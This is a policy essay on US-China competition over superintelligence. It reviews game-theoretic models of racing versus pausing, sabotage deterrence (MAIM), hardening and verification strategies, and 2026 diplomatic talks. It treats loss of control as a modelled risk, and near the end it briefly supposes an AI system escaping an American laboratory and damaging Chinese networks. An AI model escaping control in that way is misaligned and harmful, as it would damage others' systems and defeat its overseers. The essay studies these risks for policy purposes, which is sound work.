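*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from May, is about a moratorium (a pause) on developing superintelligence. Its model, developed mainly at the Belgian university KU Leuven, centres on the fear of losing control. Two states each choose to race or pause, and their choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how harmful loss of control would be, and how uncertain the technology is.

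Depending on these values, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because racing looks too dangerous |
| Trust | Both would rather pause together, but each races if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |

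The size of the winner's advantage runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The cost of losing control is a multiple of the value of winning safely. Applying the paper's formulas to two equally capable states at its lower level of uncertainty gives these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage | Cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Cost at which a state pauses even if the other races |
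|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the winner takes everything, loss of control has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good before a mutual pause can last. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the value of winning, a catastrophe half as bad is enough. A smaller prize therefore leaves more room for a pause, even if the danger of the technology hasn't changed. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect. When Roussel and colleagues double it, the winner-takes-all threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8, because a state that isn't sure it can win gains less by taking risks.

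All of these figures are based on a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from racing and none from pausing. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The surveys make 15 per cent reasonable to try, but they don't establish that it is correct. If the risk were 5 per cent, the first threshold would rise to about 2.9, even though a lower risk in this model also means a smaller increase in speed.

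The KU Leuven model doesn't include sabotage, so it can't show whether MAIM would help, but it does suggest where a threat might be useful. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both states race, the winner takes everything, and losing control would be twice as bad as winning is good. By the paper's formulas, the leader would pause and the follower would race. The leader would then have a good reason to threaten the follower's project, which reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which the follower threatens the leader. The leader would also probably have the better hackers.

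Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 to 2025, and little of it concerns the leaders who would have to agree to a pause now. Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. Two of the paper's seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That affiliation is a reason to check the paper's assumptions carefully, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

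Root does allow sabotage, and the results are less hopeful. His American and Chinese players sabotage each other in the first game, before he adds any powerful new weapons, so sabotage may not require a vast military prize.

The simple model gives the same result if sabotage is cheap enough. Suppose a covert attack costs the rival 2, works 30 per cent of the time and does no further damage. At a prize of 30, the attack prevents 4.5 of harm on average, so the rival attacks. The racer carries on because it can still expect to gain 5.5. With a small prize, the two states might therefore settle into constant minor sabotage that doesn't deter racing.

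### Strategies that don't depend on a vast prize

Frelinger and Mueller designed AGI Rideout to help the United States avoid disaster however the race turns out. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and finding ways to counter adversaries' military uses of AI. The strategy doesn't try to win the race or slow it down. It would be useful against a strong rival even if nobody gained a decisive lead, which makes it less of a gamble than a plan built around such a lead.

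Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would collect better intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-related attacks and accidents. It would also disperse, hide and harden its AI facilities.

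This resilience conflicts with MAIM because MAIM depends on sabotage succeeding. Suppose the prize is 100, a size at which the threat normally deters the racer. If the racer hardens its project until sabotage works only 30 per cent of the time, the rival would lose 20 by attacking and prevent only 15 of harm. The rival therefore leaves the project alone, and the racer goes ahead, expecting to gain 45. Supporters of Rideout could call this a success because the states have avoided a conflict, but it is a failure for supporters of MAIM because nothing stopped the bid for dominance.

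Hardening is less reliable at keeping the peace when the prize is very large. At a prize of 300, the racer would have to cut the chance of successful sabotage to about 13 per cent before the rival decided not to attack. If the racer cut it only to 30 per cent, the rival would still attack, but with less chance of success. Hardening would also protect a project from a rival that was right about the danger of losing control. In the earlier example, an attack would prevent 28 of harm without hardening but only 10.5 with it, and the dangerous project would continue.

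Governments could adopt some defences under either strategy. A country can protect its power grid, hospitals and armed forces while leaving its AI projects as exposed as before. This reduces the harm it would suffer from losing the race, and so its own reason to attack. The difficult choice is how much to protect its datacentres and its laboratories' computer systems.

Mazarr's proposal is also awkward if both countries adopt it. America would want to know more about Chinese AI while hiding more of its own. If China did the same, each would see less of the other's AI and have to rely more on the other's promise not to attack. That might be acceptable if AI progress were slow and its benefits spread widely, but it would be hard to accept during a recursion.

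Verified limits would address this problem by letting each country check that the other was holding back. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models the choice in two stages. Each country first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it can comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

The study finds that domestic oversight makes international restraint possible. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to others that they are complying. Registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports could therefore help with foreign policy as well as safety. Whether an agreement is feasible depends on the government that finds transparency more costly, so it might make sense for its rival to help pay for its monitoring.

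Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating in RAND's model, because the cheating state would suffer too. It doesn't deter a state that cheats only to get ahead, so the other state has to be able to detect the cheating. Detection becomes less useful as AGI approaches, because less time is left to punish cheating. The study recommends arrangements that link what a state receives after AGI to how it behaved beforehand. A guaranteed share of the benefits for states that complied might do this, though the winner would have to honour the guarantee.

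MAIM's supporters also want inspections, and sabotage could be one way to punish a state that cheats. If inspections were in place first, a government could limit its threat to cheating it had detected, and a state that complied would have less reason to fear a mistaken attack.

### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun to talk, though about much less than this. At a Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and wouldn't restrain either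 country's AI development. It compares them to the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

Shortly before Trump's next meeting with Xi Jinping, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would move forward there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue's aims included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good ways to test advanced models. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

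Bessent announced the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported the following week that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could comply with it fully while automating its AI research as fast as possible. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign datacentres.

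The incident channel could still reduce one danger of a sabotage-based regime, which is that an accident could be mistaken for an attack. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and damaged Chinese networks, Washington could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it, since an attacker could use the same channel to lie. The dialogue would be more useful for deterrence if the two governments also told each other which kinds of AI research they would regard as a bid for dominance, so that each knew what to avoid.
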